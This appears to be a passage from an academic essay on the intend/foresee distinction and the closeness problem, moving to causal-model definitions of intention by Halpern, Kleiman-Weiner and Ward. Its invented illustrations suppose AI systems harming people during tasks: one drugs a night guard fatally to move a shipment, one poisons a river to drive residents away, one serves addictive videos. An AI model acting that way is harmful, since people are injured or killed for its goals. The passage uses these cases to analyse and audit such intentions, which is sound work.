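Bennett later suggested, in a passage Delaney quotes, that two results are bound together if an ordinary person can't conceive of any way to get one without the other. We can easily imagine bombs accurate enough to destroy a factory and spare the people nearby, but we have no idea how anyone could restore people who had been blown to pieces. This test gives the expected answers about the two bombers, but Delaney complains that he can't tell how to extend it to new cases, such as killing one of two conjoined twins who share vital organs.

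Delaney's 2006 proposal comes in two forms. In one, the agent has a single complex intention, for example to detonate the bomb and kill the civilians. In the other, the agent has two intentions, and no rational person could have one without the other; the deaths are then an unwelcome end. Delaney admits that both forms are awkward. The first makes the deaths part of the means although they are useless, and the second makes them an end although nobody wants them. The second form also does not fit the sorting used here, because calling the potholer's death an end would erase the distinction between his friends and someone who had always wanted him dead.

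Delaney also uses closeness to explain why it matters whether the victims are targets. Suppose a munitions store is near a group of civilians, and a pilot aims at the civilians because their movements show his guidance system where the store is. The pilot has no use for their deaths, but Delaney thinks he intends them. Delaney says the same of fishermen who find tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them, and then cast their nets over both. These cases are easier to sort if we separate what the agent needed from what happened as a result. The pilot needed the civilians' positions and the fishermen needed the dolphins', so both used their victims, but neither needed them to die.

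Delaney withdrew part of his proposal in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (2015). He had drawn on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a result belongs to a complex intention if it was a strong reason not to act and the agent went ahead anyway. Civilian deaths are always a strong reason not to bomb a factory, so on this account the tactical bomber intends them too. Delaney now calls the closeness problem "technically intractable" and says that defenders of double effect have to rely on judgement. He compares this to the American judge Potter Stewart's remark that he could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it.

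Others have had no more success finding a criterion. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless criticised Delaney's proposal in a 2015 paper on why solutions to the problem fall short. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, sets out to defend double effect but acknowledges that it is hard to specify a criterion that is neither arbitrary nor open to counterexamples. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest is a dilemma that nobody has solved.

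The idea of closeness still has some use in predicting what an agent will do. If the agent can never get one result without the other, it will pursue both or neither, so we can treat them as one. People living under the flight path gain nothing from learning that the bomber wants them motionless for a month rather than dead. We can no longer treat the results as one when the agent can get one without the other, as the woman with the flame-thrower can once someone hands her a stun gun.

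A looser standard also makes it easier to do what Delaney calls "backsolving", where we first decide which acts are permissible and then adjust our account of what the agent intended until the doctrine gives that verdict. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, reports a similar complaint from Bennett and others that people apply the distinction arbitrarily. Anyone who uses closeness to sort harms should therefore be able to say what makes two results close without mentioning how bad they are.

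### Asking how the agent used the victim

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victim in something because the victim's involvement would serve the agent's purpose. If so, and the victim was harmed as a result, the agent caused the harm by what Quinn calls direct agency. If the agent had no such plan for the victim, or the plan did not contribute to the harm, the agency was indirect.

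This sorts the bombers without any measure of closeness. The terror bomber intends the explosion to hit the civilians, and we don't need to settle whether he also intends them to die. The tactical bomber has no plans for the civilians. Quinn also discusses Lewis's bomber, and answers that this bomber means his bombs to explode over the civilians, which is enough to involve them. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for its purposes.

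Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn's account still faces the problem of closeness. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam away with an invented story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing along the route and foresees that one will kill Sam, and one does. This is direct agency, because Jack used Sam's absence and Sam died because Jack sent him away. But Sam's death was no more useful to Jack than the civilians' deaths are to the tactical bomber.

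Quinn could reply that the same aspect of the plan must both help the agent and harm the victim. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but Sam died because he was on a dangerous road. This reply would also excuse the terror bomber, though, because he benefits from the civilians seeming dead, while they are harmed by actually dying. To condemn the bomber but not Jack, Quinn would need to say how close the useful part of the plan must be to the harmful part.

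The objection is serious if direct agency is meant to replace intended harm, but much less serious if we treat them as two separate findings. Jack used Sam but did not intend Sam's death, and we learn more from knowing both facts than from knowing only one.

In another example, a bomb in a black box sits next to a box of valuable books. In one version, we send Mary to carry the bomb away without telling her what it is, and it kills her. In the other, we give her a steel case and ask her to put the books in it, knowing that the bomb will probably kill her while she is there. She forgets what we asked, carries the bomb away and dies. Fischer and colleagues point out that Quinn's definition makes the first version direct agency and the second indirect, because in the second she never did what we had planned for her. It seems odd for her mistake to change how we classify our action. The natural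 remedy is to judge the plan as it stood when we sent her, just as Duff judges failure by what the agent believed when it acted.

McMahan adds that Quinn's definition covers too much. If we ask a wealthy uncle to roll up the car windows in a storm and lightning kills him, he has come to harm because we involved him in our plans. Quinn limits his principle to acts that would violate the victim's rights whatever the agent intended, and asking someone to roll up the windows violates no rights. But this limit also exempts a nephew who sends his uncle out hoping for a one-in-a-million lightning strike, since he makes the same harmless request.

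McMahan's own version keeps Quinn's focus on the victim but replaces the condition about rights. It covers an agent that intends to involve someone in its plans and intends an effect on that person that meets one of three conditions:

- The effect is itself a harm.
- The agent believes that the effect is a harm under another description.
- The agent believes that the effect is enough to cause a significant harm, or a high probability of one.

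McMahan's account covers the hopeful nephew because he intends to expose his uncle to a risk, which McMahan counts as bad for the uncle. It does not cover someone who just wants the windows rolled up, because the risk is tiny. It covers the terror bomber because he believes that bombs landing on people are enough to kill them. McMahan claims that intending the bombs to land on people is morally equivalent to intending their deaths, not that the bomber strictly intends the deaths.

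An advantage of the definition is that it depends on what the agent believed, which we can sometimes check. A disadvantage is that it treats using the flame-thrower in self-defence like an intentional killing. McMahan accepts this and says the attacker's guilt is what justifies the killing. The definition also seems not to cover a bomber described by Fischer and colleagues. On its final approach, the bomber's plane creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy the city is gone. By then nothing can stop the bombs from falling, but the bomber doesn't need anything to happen to the civilians. Nelkin and Rickless have since defended a principle developed from Quinn's, so this approach still has supporters.

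### The sedated guard

We can compare these answers using an invented case. An AI system has to get a shipment out through a loading door between two and three in the morning. A night guard closes the door on his rounds, so the system arranges for a sedative to go into his coffee. The system knows that the only dose it can get will put him to sleep before two and is certain to kill him at about four.

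Suppose the system assigns a utility of 10 to getting the shipment out and -1 to drugging the guard. It expects a total of 9 if it drugs him and 0 if it does nothing. If the guard were certain to sleep from two to three anyway, doing nothing would yield 10 and the system would not drug him, so by the guarantee test it intended the sedation. If he were certain to die at four anyway but would be awake until then, doing nothing would still yield 0 and the system would still drug him, so by the same test his death is a by-product. The failure and belief tests also classify his death as a by-product, because the shipment would have gone out even if he had survived.

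| Answer | Sedation | Death | Use made of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading (Moschella) | Intended as a means | By-product | No separate finding |
| Closeness as inconceivability (Bennett's later suggestion) | Intended as a means | By-product, because a safe dose is easy to imagine | No separate finding |
| Closeness by judgement (Delaney) | Intended as a means | Intended if the dose and the death seem too close to separate | No separate finding |
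| Direct agency (Quinn) | Intended as a means | Harm by direct agency, whether or not the system intended it | The system drugged him to serve its purpose |
| McMahan's revision | Intended as a means | Morally equivalent to intended, because the system believed the dose would kill | The system drugged him to serve its purpose |

The system intended to sedate the guard, according to every answer. The answers differ almost entirely over whether it intended his death, and even the two versions of closeness can give different results on that. We can therefore report the sedation as intended with some confidence, and we can say that the system used the guard's unconsciousness to keep the door open, whichever theory we prefer.

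How quickly the drug kills also matters. With the slow dose, the guard dies an hour after the system has finished with the door, so his death can't have helped. If the drug instead stops his heart at once, his death is what keeps him away from the door. Delaney's objection to Bennett then applies, because the system needed the guard out of the way and chose to do that by killing him. A strict reader would still say that the system needed him out of the way only until three. Someone who reads only that "the system disabled the guard" can't tell whether the drug killed him slowly or at once.

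The strict reading is the most useful for working out how to repair the system. A harmless sedative would satisfy a system that needed the guard only to sleep, but not one that needed him dead, perhaps because he could identify a shipment it wanted to keep secret. But the strict reading is a poor basis for a rule about what the system may do. On that reading, a rule against intentional killing would not have stopped a system that needed only the sleep from drugging the guard. McMahan's version would be a better model for the rule because it covers a system that deliberately does something to a person while believing the act will kill him.

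### Writing down the description

A verdict should therefore always include the description of the harm on which it is based. "The death was a by-product" is incomplete. A better record would be: "The system intended the guard to be unconscious from two to three. It expected the dose to kill him at about four, but its plan did not depend on his death."

We should then try a few nearby descriptions and report any that reverse the verdict. Bennett's examples suggest varying how long the harm lasts, as with the union, and whether it had to be real or only apparent, as with the terror bomber. We can also separate what happened to the victim from what it led to, as with the guard's sleep and his death. If we describe the harm as "giving the guard a lethal dose", the system intended it, because it chose that dose, but if we describe it as "the guard's death", the strict verdict is that it was a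 by-product. We should report both verdicts, because a reader who saw only one could misunderstand what the system did.

We should choose the descriptions before deciding how bad the outcome was, so that we don't pick them to fit a verdict. The agent should also be able to tell them apart. In an argument that Bennett discusses, the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that someone who has only ever thought of two results as a lump does not intend one without the other. If the system's plan contained a single step called "remove the guard", and nothing in it distinguished a sleeping guard from a dead one, we would have no grounds for saying that it intended only to put him to sleep. We could say that the system intended to remove the guard, and that its plan did not specify whether he would survive. The same issue arises when we write the test as a causal model and have to choose its variables,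 and the verdict on some imagined catastrophes depends on that choice.

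## Writing the test as a causal model

To build a causal model of an agent's choice, we have to state which results we treat as separate, what the agent believes about their causes, how much it values each of them, and which other actions it could have taken. We can leave these vague when we pose the test as a question in words, but stating them turns the guarantee test into a calculation that anyone can check. We can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

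### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, with an equation for how each one depends on others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The variable A is 1 if the person pulls the lever and 0 if not. Two more variables represent the deaths, with the equations "the five die = 1 − A" and "the one dies = A".

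In an invented example, an AI system runs a factory beside a river and chooses between two processes. The fast process produces 10 units of output, costs 1 and poisons the river. The standard process produces 6 units, costs nothing and leaves the river clean. If the river is poisoned, the people who live beside it move away. The system tries to maximize its utility, which is output minus cost. The fast process has a utility of 9 and the standard process has a utility of 6, so the system chooses the fast one.

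We can write most of this down at once:

- A = 1 for the fast process and 0 for the standard one
- Poisoning: P = A
- Residents leaving: R = P
- Cost: C = A
- Utility: U = Y − C, where Y is output

The equation for output depends on why the fast process produces more. In the by-product model, the machinery works faster, so Y = 6 + 4A. In the displacement model, the machinery runs at the same speed, but the factory has to stop at night while people live nearby. The poison drives them out, which lets the factory run all night, so Y = 6 + 4R.

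Whichever process the system chooses, every variable has the same value in both models, so nobody could tell which model is right even from perfect records of the factory's output, its costs, the state of the river and the number of residents. The models differ only in what would happen if the river were poisonous while the factory ran the standard process.

To answer that, we intervene by replacing the equation P = A with P = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. Learning that the river is poisonous is different, because it lets us infer that the factory is running the fast process and producing 10 units. If a stranger poisons the river while the factory runs the standard process, output stays at 6 in the by-product model and rises to 10 in the displacement model. An intervention changes only the variable we set and the variables that depend on it, which is the restriction Bennett needed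 for his two bombers.

An agent is usually unsure about some of this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent its uncertainty by assigning a probability to each combination of a causal model and a context, where the context is everything the model takes as given, such as the weather. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its utilities across all combinations, each weighted by the combination's probability.

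These probabilities describe what the agent believes, which may be false. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an action only if it has an alternative and expects no alternative to be better. Louis thinks it very unlikely that the pedestrian is his uncle and would prefer not to hit him, so he does not intend to run him over or to kill his uncle by doing so.

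### The definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define what it means to intend to affect a set of variables, O, by doing an action, a. We compare a with the actions in a reference set, REF(a), which contains some or all of the agent's alternatives. The agent intends to affect O if there is a set O′, containing O and perhaps other variables as well, that meets two conditions:

(a) Σ Pr(M, c) × u(A ← a) ≤ max Σ Pr(M, c) × u(A ← a′, O′ ← O′(a))

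(b) For every smaller set S inside O′: Σ Pr(M, c) × u(A ← a) > max Σ Pr(M, c) × u(A ← a′, S ← S(a))

The left-hand side, which is the same in both conditions, is the expected utility of what the agent actually did. Pr(M, c) is the probability that the agent gives to causal model M and context c, and u(A ← a) is the utility of the world that results in that model and context if the agent does a. The expected utility is the sum of Pr(M, c) times u(A ← a) over all combinations of M and c.

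On the right-hand side of (a), the agent does some other action a′ from the reference set, but we intervene to give the variables in O′ the values they would have had under a, written O′(a). "Max" means that we use whichever a′ is best for the agent. Condition (a) therefore holds if some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent as a, with O′ fixed at O′(a).

Condition (b) requires O′ to be a minimal sufficient set, meaning that if we supply only some of its results, or none, every alternative is worse than what the agent did.

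In the factory, the reference set contains only the standard process. The fast process is worth 9, so we fix different results at the values they would have under the fast process and check whether the standard process is then worth at least 9.

| Result held as under the fast process | Standard process, by-product model | Standard process, displacement model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 10 |
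| Residents leaving | 6 | 10 |
| Output | 10 | 10 |

In the by-product model, a poisonous river is no use to a system that is running the standard process. Output is sufficient on its own, so the system intended to affect output, and the poisoning was a by-product. In the displacement model, the system could have run the standard process, let the river be poisoned anyway and collected 10, so it intended the poisoning. It also intended the residents to leave and the output to rise. The definition does not separate means from ends, and it picks out the variables an agent meant to affect without saying which of their possible values it wanted. (Ward and colleagues later corrected the authors' method for finding that value.)

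The calculation includes a world in which the standard process produces 10 units, which cannot happen in the by-product model. Ashton objects to the definition's use of such worlds. He imagines a plane owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance, and asks how much the owner would value a payout if the plane had not exploded. If we say that the payout would be worthless, the definition can count the explosion as intended, but for the wrong reason, because we have treated a fact about how insurance works as one of the owner's preferences. Ashton suggests that the owner would prefer to be paid without the explosion. The remedy is to assign utility only to what the agent cares about and represent everything else in the equations. The same care was necessary with the party host, whose friends' cleaning was worth 8 only if there was a mess.

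Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not start with complete probabilities and utilities, that constructing these takes work, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule for making decisions. They suggest trying the definition with a set of probability distributions instead of one, or with a rule such as maximin, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

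Even if we accept expected utility, a yes-or-no verdict can hide how much the system relied on the harm. Suppose the system is unsure why the fast process produces more, and gives probability p to the displacement model. If we guarantee the poisoning, the standard process has an expected value of 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, which reaches the fast process's 9 when p is 0.75. The system therefore intended the poisoning at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.7, although it relied on the poison almost as much. The belief test has the same threshold here, because without any poisoning the fast process would be worth 9 − 4p, against 6 for the standard process. Kamm's version is stricter, since a harm is intended if losing it would take away some reason for acting. By that standard the system intended the poisoning even at p = 0.5, when it expected the poison to add 2 units of output. Reporting the threshold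 along with the verdict is more informative.

### Why the set has to be the smallest

The second condition deals with agents that have more than one reason for acting. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Sibella is going to have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he goes to jail, and is indifferent to Sibella's death.

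The example does not include a probability of jail, so suppose Louis puts it at 10 per cent, which lowers the expected value of planting the bomb by 20, to 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 100, so Louis intended to kill Rufus. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 0, so her death is not sufficient. Guaranteeing both deaths would also keep Louis at home, but the pair is not a smallest set, because guaranteeing Rufus's death alone would be enough. Without condition (b), Sibella's death would count as intended merely because we had listed it with Rufus's.

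If Louis instead gets 50 from each death, the bomb is still worth 80. If we guarantee Rufus's death, staying at home is worth 50, and Louis still plants the bomb to kill Sibella. If we guarantee hers, he still plants it to kill Rufus. Testing one death at a time, we would therefore conclude that he intended neither. If we guarantee both, staying at home is worth 100, so he stays there. The smallest sufficient set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

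The same method handles reasons that are each too weak to move the agent alone. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would not give for any one of these benefits alone. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. All three benefits are among her reasons for giving, but being on the mailing list is not, because adding it to any set of benefits never changes whether she gives.

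The exact wording of condition (b) matters. In his restatement, Ashton compares O′ only with smaller sets that still contain O, so any by-product would count as intended. If O is the poisoning in the by-product model, the set containing poisoning and output is sufficient. The only smaller set that still contains the poisoning is poisoning alone, which is not sufficient, so the larger set passes and the poisoning counts as intended. Under the original wording, we must also compare the larger set with output alone, which is sufficient, so the larger set fails. Ashton's analysis of the bombed plane still treats the passengers' deaths as unintended, so the restatement is probably a slip, but anyone who programs the test from it will get wrong answers.

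Trying every set can take a long time, because ten variables have more than a thousand subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect the general problem is very hard to compute, but they expect it to be manageable in practice because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes.

### Choosing the variables

So far the factory model has had a single variable for poisoning. Suppose that in the displacement model the poison makes residents ill, the illness drives them away, and some later die. We can then give illness and death separate variables. The system intended the illness, because guaranteeing it raises the standard process to 10. It did not intend the deaths, because guaranteeing them without the illness would not drive the residents away, and the standard process would stay at 6.

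If we use one variable for "residents fall ill and some die", guaranteeing that outcome drives the residents away and raises the standard process to 10. Under the test, the system then intended the whole result, including the deaths, even though nothing has changed in the factory or the system.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in the loop version of the trolley problem, where the side track curves back to the main one. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because the man on the loop stops it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, the person who pulls the lever counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If the model leaves out the hit and has his death stop the trolley, the person counts as intending his death. They think the second model is appropriate if the person cannot imagine hitting the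 man without killing him.

This is the closeness problem again. Causal models do not solve it, but they show which assumption we are making. The paper's advice fits Harman's point about results that an agent thinks of as a lump. We should therefore use separate variables for illness and death if the system itself treated them separately, for example by forecasting them in separate columns.

Separating illness from death does not automatically excuse the deaths either, because the equations have to be right as well as the list of variables. If the residents stayed while they were only ill and left when their neighbours began to die, then R depends on death, and guaranteeing the deaths would raise the standard process to 10.

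Too few variables can also make us miss something an agent intended. In another example from the paper, a student can study for an exam. Studying itself has a utility of −1 for her, but it brings good grades, worth 10, and the grades bring a job, worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows and not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10. The grades alone are a smallest sufficient set, so by the definition she did not intend to get the job, which seems wrong.

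Sander Beckers pointed out this case, and the paper solves it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and attaching the first 10 units of utility to that. Guaranteeing the accomplishment alone or the job alone now gives her only 10, while guaranteeing both gives her 20, so both are intended. Similarly, an agent may want one harm for its own sake and also want a second harm that follows from it. If the model has only one variable for the first harm, the test can fail to count the second as intended.

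### Choosing the alternatives

The test can go wrong if the reference set includes every other action open to the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the case of Daniel, a philanthropist who gets 1 unit of utility for every school or clinic he supports. Running any programme reduces his utility by 1. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net utility of 8. Programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net utility of 6. Doing nothing gives him 0. He chooses programme 1, and it seems clear that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

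Suppose we compare programme 1 with both alternatives. If we guarantee the 5 schools, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. If we guarantee the 4 clinics instead, programme 2 is worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and he would not switch. So the schools are sufficient by themselves, and by the definition he did not intend to affect the clinics. If we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics gives him 4, both less than 8. Guaranteeing both gives him 9, which is more than 8, so he intended both.

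What Daniel intended depends on the reference set. He preferred programme 1 to programme 2 because of the schools, but he preferred it to doing nothing because of both the schools and the clinics. In another of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative was an equally well-paid job that would have pleased his parents.

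Comparing an action only with doing nothing can misclassify a harm, as the displacement model shows. Suppose the factory system has a third option, to shut down, with no output and no cost. If shutting down is the only action in the reference set, guaranteeing the poisoning achieves nothing, because an idle factory produces nothing however few neighbours it has. Guaranteeing the output is sufficient on its own. The verdict is then that the system intended to affect output and that the poisoning was a by-product, even though the system chose the fast process over the standard one only because the poison would clear the neighbourhood. Putting the standard process back into the reference set restores the correct verdict, that the poisoning was intended.

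Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a reason for including an alternative of this kind. An agent can save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes, save George and keep them clean, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes is worth −10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we find that he intended to save George but not that he intended to save his shoes. If we include the rescue of Tom and Jim, guaranteeing clean shoes raises the value of that option to 19, which is more than 9, and we find that he also intended to save his shoes. They suggest building the reference set from actions that seem appropriate from various points of view, including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which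 actions these are.

For the factory, we should at least include the harmless alternative that the system rejected and name it in the verdict: "The system intended the poisoning when it chose the fast process over the standard one." The verdict also depends on which actions we treat as possible. If someone acts with a gun to his head, then under the paper's rule he intended the action if we list refusing and being shot as an option, but not if we list only the action he took.

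### A harm that is merely welcome

The third way the modeller can change the verdict involves the agent's tastes. In the by-product model, the machinery is faster and the poison does not increase output. Suppose the system also assigns some utility, w, to the poisoning itself, perhaps because its training happened to reward signs of a poisonous river. The fast process is then worth 9 + w, and the standard process is still worth 6.

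| | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast process | 9.5 | 11 |
| Standard process with poisoning guaranteed | 6.5 | 8 |
| Standard process with output guaranteed | 10 | 10 |
| Standard process with both guaranteed | 10.5 | 12 |

When w is 0.5, guaranteed output is sufficient, so the poisoning is a by-product. When w is 2, neither result is sufficient alone, but the two together are, so the system intended the poisoning. Yet in both cases the system would still have chosen the fast process if it left the river clean, because it would be worth 9 against 6.

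The verdict changes when w passes 1, the extra cost of the fast process, because above that point the poisoning alone would outweigh the cost. If the fast process produced no more than the standard one, a system with w = 2 would still choose it, for a utility of 7 rather than 6, but a system with w = 0.5 would not. So the definition identifies a harm that could have been a sufficient reason for the system's choice, but it doesn't show that the system acted on that reason. The same problem arose with the honest man and the lost wallet.

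Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with this structure, a version of the trolley problem in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They conclude that whoever pulls the lever intends both to kill him and to save the five. That is right if the person had both aims. But someone who thought only of the five, and who knew about the bomb plot but gave it no weight in the decision, would have the same utilities and so receive the same verdict.

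We have to go back to the evidence of planning and persistence to find out what the agent's reasons were, but the calculation as it stands is more useful for working out how to stop the poisoning. Suppose an engineer installs a clean process that also produces 10 units and costs nothing extra. A system with w = 0.5 would switch to it, because the clean process scores 10 and poisoning the river scores 9.5. A system with w = 2 would keep poisoning the river, because that would score 11.

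Even a small positive weight on poisoning can decide the choice if the alternatives are close enough. Suppose the clean process also produces 10 units and costs 1, like the fast one. A system with w = 0.5 gets 9 from the clean process and 9.5 from the fast one, so it keeps using the fast one. Once the clean process is in the reference set, guaranteeing the poisoning under either process makes their values equal, so the poisoning counts as intended. That seems correct, because the system had nothing else to gain by choosing the fast process.

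### Comparing a model with people's judgements

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) tested a related definition against people's judgments about trolley problems. It used influence diagrams, which are causal models with separate nodes for decisions, states of the world and sources of utility. The definition takes the best outcome the agent can foresee under its best plan, and counts as intended a minimal set of nodes in that outcome whose removal would change the plan. Removing nodes is closer to taking the harm away than to making it certain.

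The factory gets the same verdicts this way. If we remove the poisoning from the by-product model, the system still chooses the fast process. If we remove it from the displacement model, the residents stay, the fast process is worth only 5, and the system switches to the standard one. Removal does not cure the problem with welcome harms either. When w is 2, the system keeps choosing the fast process if we remove only the output or only the poisoning, and it stops when we remove both. Both therefore count as intended. (Ashton finds the 2015 wording about removing nodes ambiguous, and his own version instead forbids a node from taking the value the agent foresaw.)

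Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also model an observer who does not know the agent's utilities and has to infer them. The observer starts with probabilities for what the agent might want and which norms it might follow. The program draws a possible set of desires at random, works out what an agent with those desires would do and intend, and keeps the draw only if the action matches the one the observer saw. The remaining draws show how likely it is that the agent intended harm.

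To test this, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch to send a trolley from the main track to a side track. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to judge whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

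In every combination, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save those on the main track than to kill those on the side track. They were most likely to say that he meant to kill when throwing the switch saved no more lives than it cost, or when it sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. In the five-parameter version, the observer gives a 55 per cent chance that Hank follows a norm of putting loved ones first, which would make his brother count for as much as 30 strangers. The model's predictions about permissibility gave a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved or lost.

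These high correlations are weaker evidence for the counterfactual part of the model than they appear. All 11 combinations used the same layout of tracks, in which hitting the person on the side track never helps to save anyone. The combinations differed only in how many people were at risk and whether Hank loved one of them. The experiment therefore tested how people infer a stranger's desires from his choice, but not whether their judgements change when the causal structure changes and the payoffs stay the same, as in the two versions of the factory. The model's parameters were also fitted to the answers, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be for predictions made in advance.

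The loop is the natural test of causal structure. For that case, the researchers relied on earlier findings that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop than on an ordinary side track. Kleiman-Weiner's *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018) adds a study by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, who found that people also judge the agent in the loop more responsible and her action more intentional. The model predicts the direction of both findings, but neither measures how closely the model's numbers match people's answers.

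Kleiman-Weiner also describes a case in which people could reasonably disagree about the agent's intention. A trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a switch will send it towards five, and a second switch that could then divert it to an empty track has a 90 per cent chance of failing. Throwing the first switch therefore leads to 3.5 more expected deaths than doing nothing. Somebody who throws it may want people to die, or he may be a gambler who would rather take a small chance of saving everybody than let one person die for certain. His action fits both explanations, so observers' judgements depend on how common they think murderers and gamblers are.

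The wording of the questions also affects what such experiments measure. Participants in the 2015 study said whether Hank acted "in order to" kill, which is close to what the definition means. People use the word "intentional" more loosely, as Knobe found. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that human participants gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 out of 10, against 4.47 for beneficial ones. In the by-product model, the poisoning is unintended whether it harms the river or benefits it. In the same study, three pretrained language models rated harmful and beneficial side effects about the same, but their ratings differed clearly after finetuning. Anyone who asks people or finetuned language models to sort an AI system's harms should therefore ask what the system was trying to achieve by causing the harm,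 rather than whether the harm was intentional.

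## Identifying the intended outcome and telling ends from means

The definition in the last section can show that the surgical robot meant to affect whether its patient lived, but not whether it wanted him to live or die. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* gives a second definition for this purpose. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, its action could produce that value, and no other value the action could produce would be better for the agent. Ward and colleagues found two faults in this definition and proposed a replacement.

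### The sleeping viewer

Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when people watch them. Half the users like comedy and half like drama. A user who is awake will watch the kind she likes, or anything addictive. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app on and the videos keep playing. No outcome gives the algorithm more utility, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep.

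Suppose, to illustrate the problem, that a user is an awake comedy fan with probability 0.4, an awake drama fan with probability 0.4 and asleep with probability 0.2. An awake viewer is worth 1 to the algorithm and a sleeping one is worth 3. Showing everybody addictive videos is then worth 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A dull default feed that no awake user would watch is worth only 0.6, all from sleeping users.

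The algorithm chooses the addictive videos, and viewing can then take one of two values, "watching" or "playing to a sleeper". The second is worth more, so by the earlier definition the algorithm intended its videos to play to sleepers and did not intend awake users to watch. Both conclusions are wrong, since the algorithm could not influence who fell asleep and chose addictive videos only because awake users would watch them.

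The second mistake would matter even if nobody fell asleep, because agents often act to bring about results that are not the best they could hope for. Suppose a factory system expects its poison to drive out most of the neighbours and sees a small chance of driving out all of them, which it would prefer. Under the earlier definition, the only outcome the system intended was driving out all of them.

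### Fixing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues' remedy is to ask what the agent intended in each setting. A setting specifies everything that the model leaves to chance, such as whether the user is asleep and what she likes. They also compare policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that says what the agent will do given what it can observe. The calculation has four steps:

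1. Take the agent's policy, π, and an alternative policy, π̂, from the reference set.
2. Choose some variables and, for each one, the settings in which to fix it. In those settings, give the variable the value it would have had under π. In all other settings, leave its equation alone.
3. Check whether π̂ is now at least as good for the agent as π was.
4. Check that no smaller choice of variables or settings would have been enough.

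If the choice passes, the agent intentionally caused those values in those settings. In symbols, step 3 requires

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with each Y fixed as under π in the settings w^Y)

where E is the expected value, U is the agent's total utility, Y stands for each variable we fix and w^Y is the set of settings in which we fix it. The probabilities and equations are the agent's own, so Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention.

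For the recommender, we start from the default feed, which is worth 0.6. If we guarantee that comedy fans watch, its value rises to 1.0. If we guarantee that drama fans watch too, its value rises to 1.4, the same as that of the addictive videos. Guaranteeing that the videos play to sleepers adds nothing, because they would play anyway. So the algorithm intended awake users to watch but did not intend to play videos to sleepers.

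The answer still depends on the alternative. Showing everybody comedy is worth 1.0, but it would be worth 1.4 if we guaranteed that drama fans watch. The algorithm therefore chose addictive videos over comedy only to get the drama fans to watch.

A tied policy in the reference set can change which outcomes count as intended. The algorithm can see what each user likes, and showing videos that match the user's taste is worth 1.4, the same as showing addictive ones. If we put the matching policy in the reference set, it equals the addictive one before we fix anything, so no outcome counts as intended under the definition. That is reasonable if we are asking why the algorithm chose the addictive policy over the matching one, since it had no reason to prefer either. But Ward and colleagues say that the algorithm intends people to watch when it shows them addictive videos, and to get that answer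 we have to leave the tied policy out.

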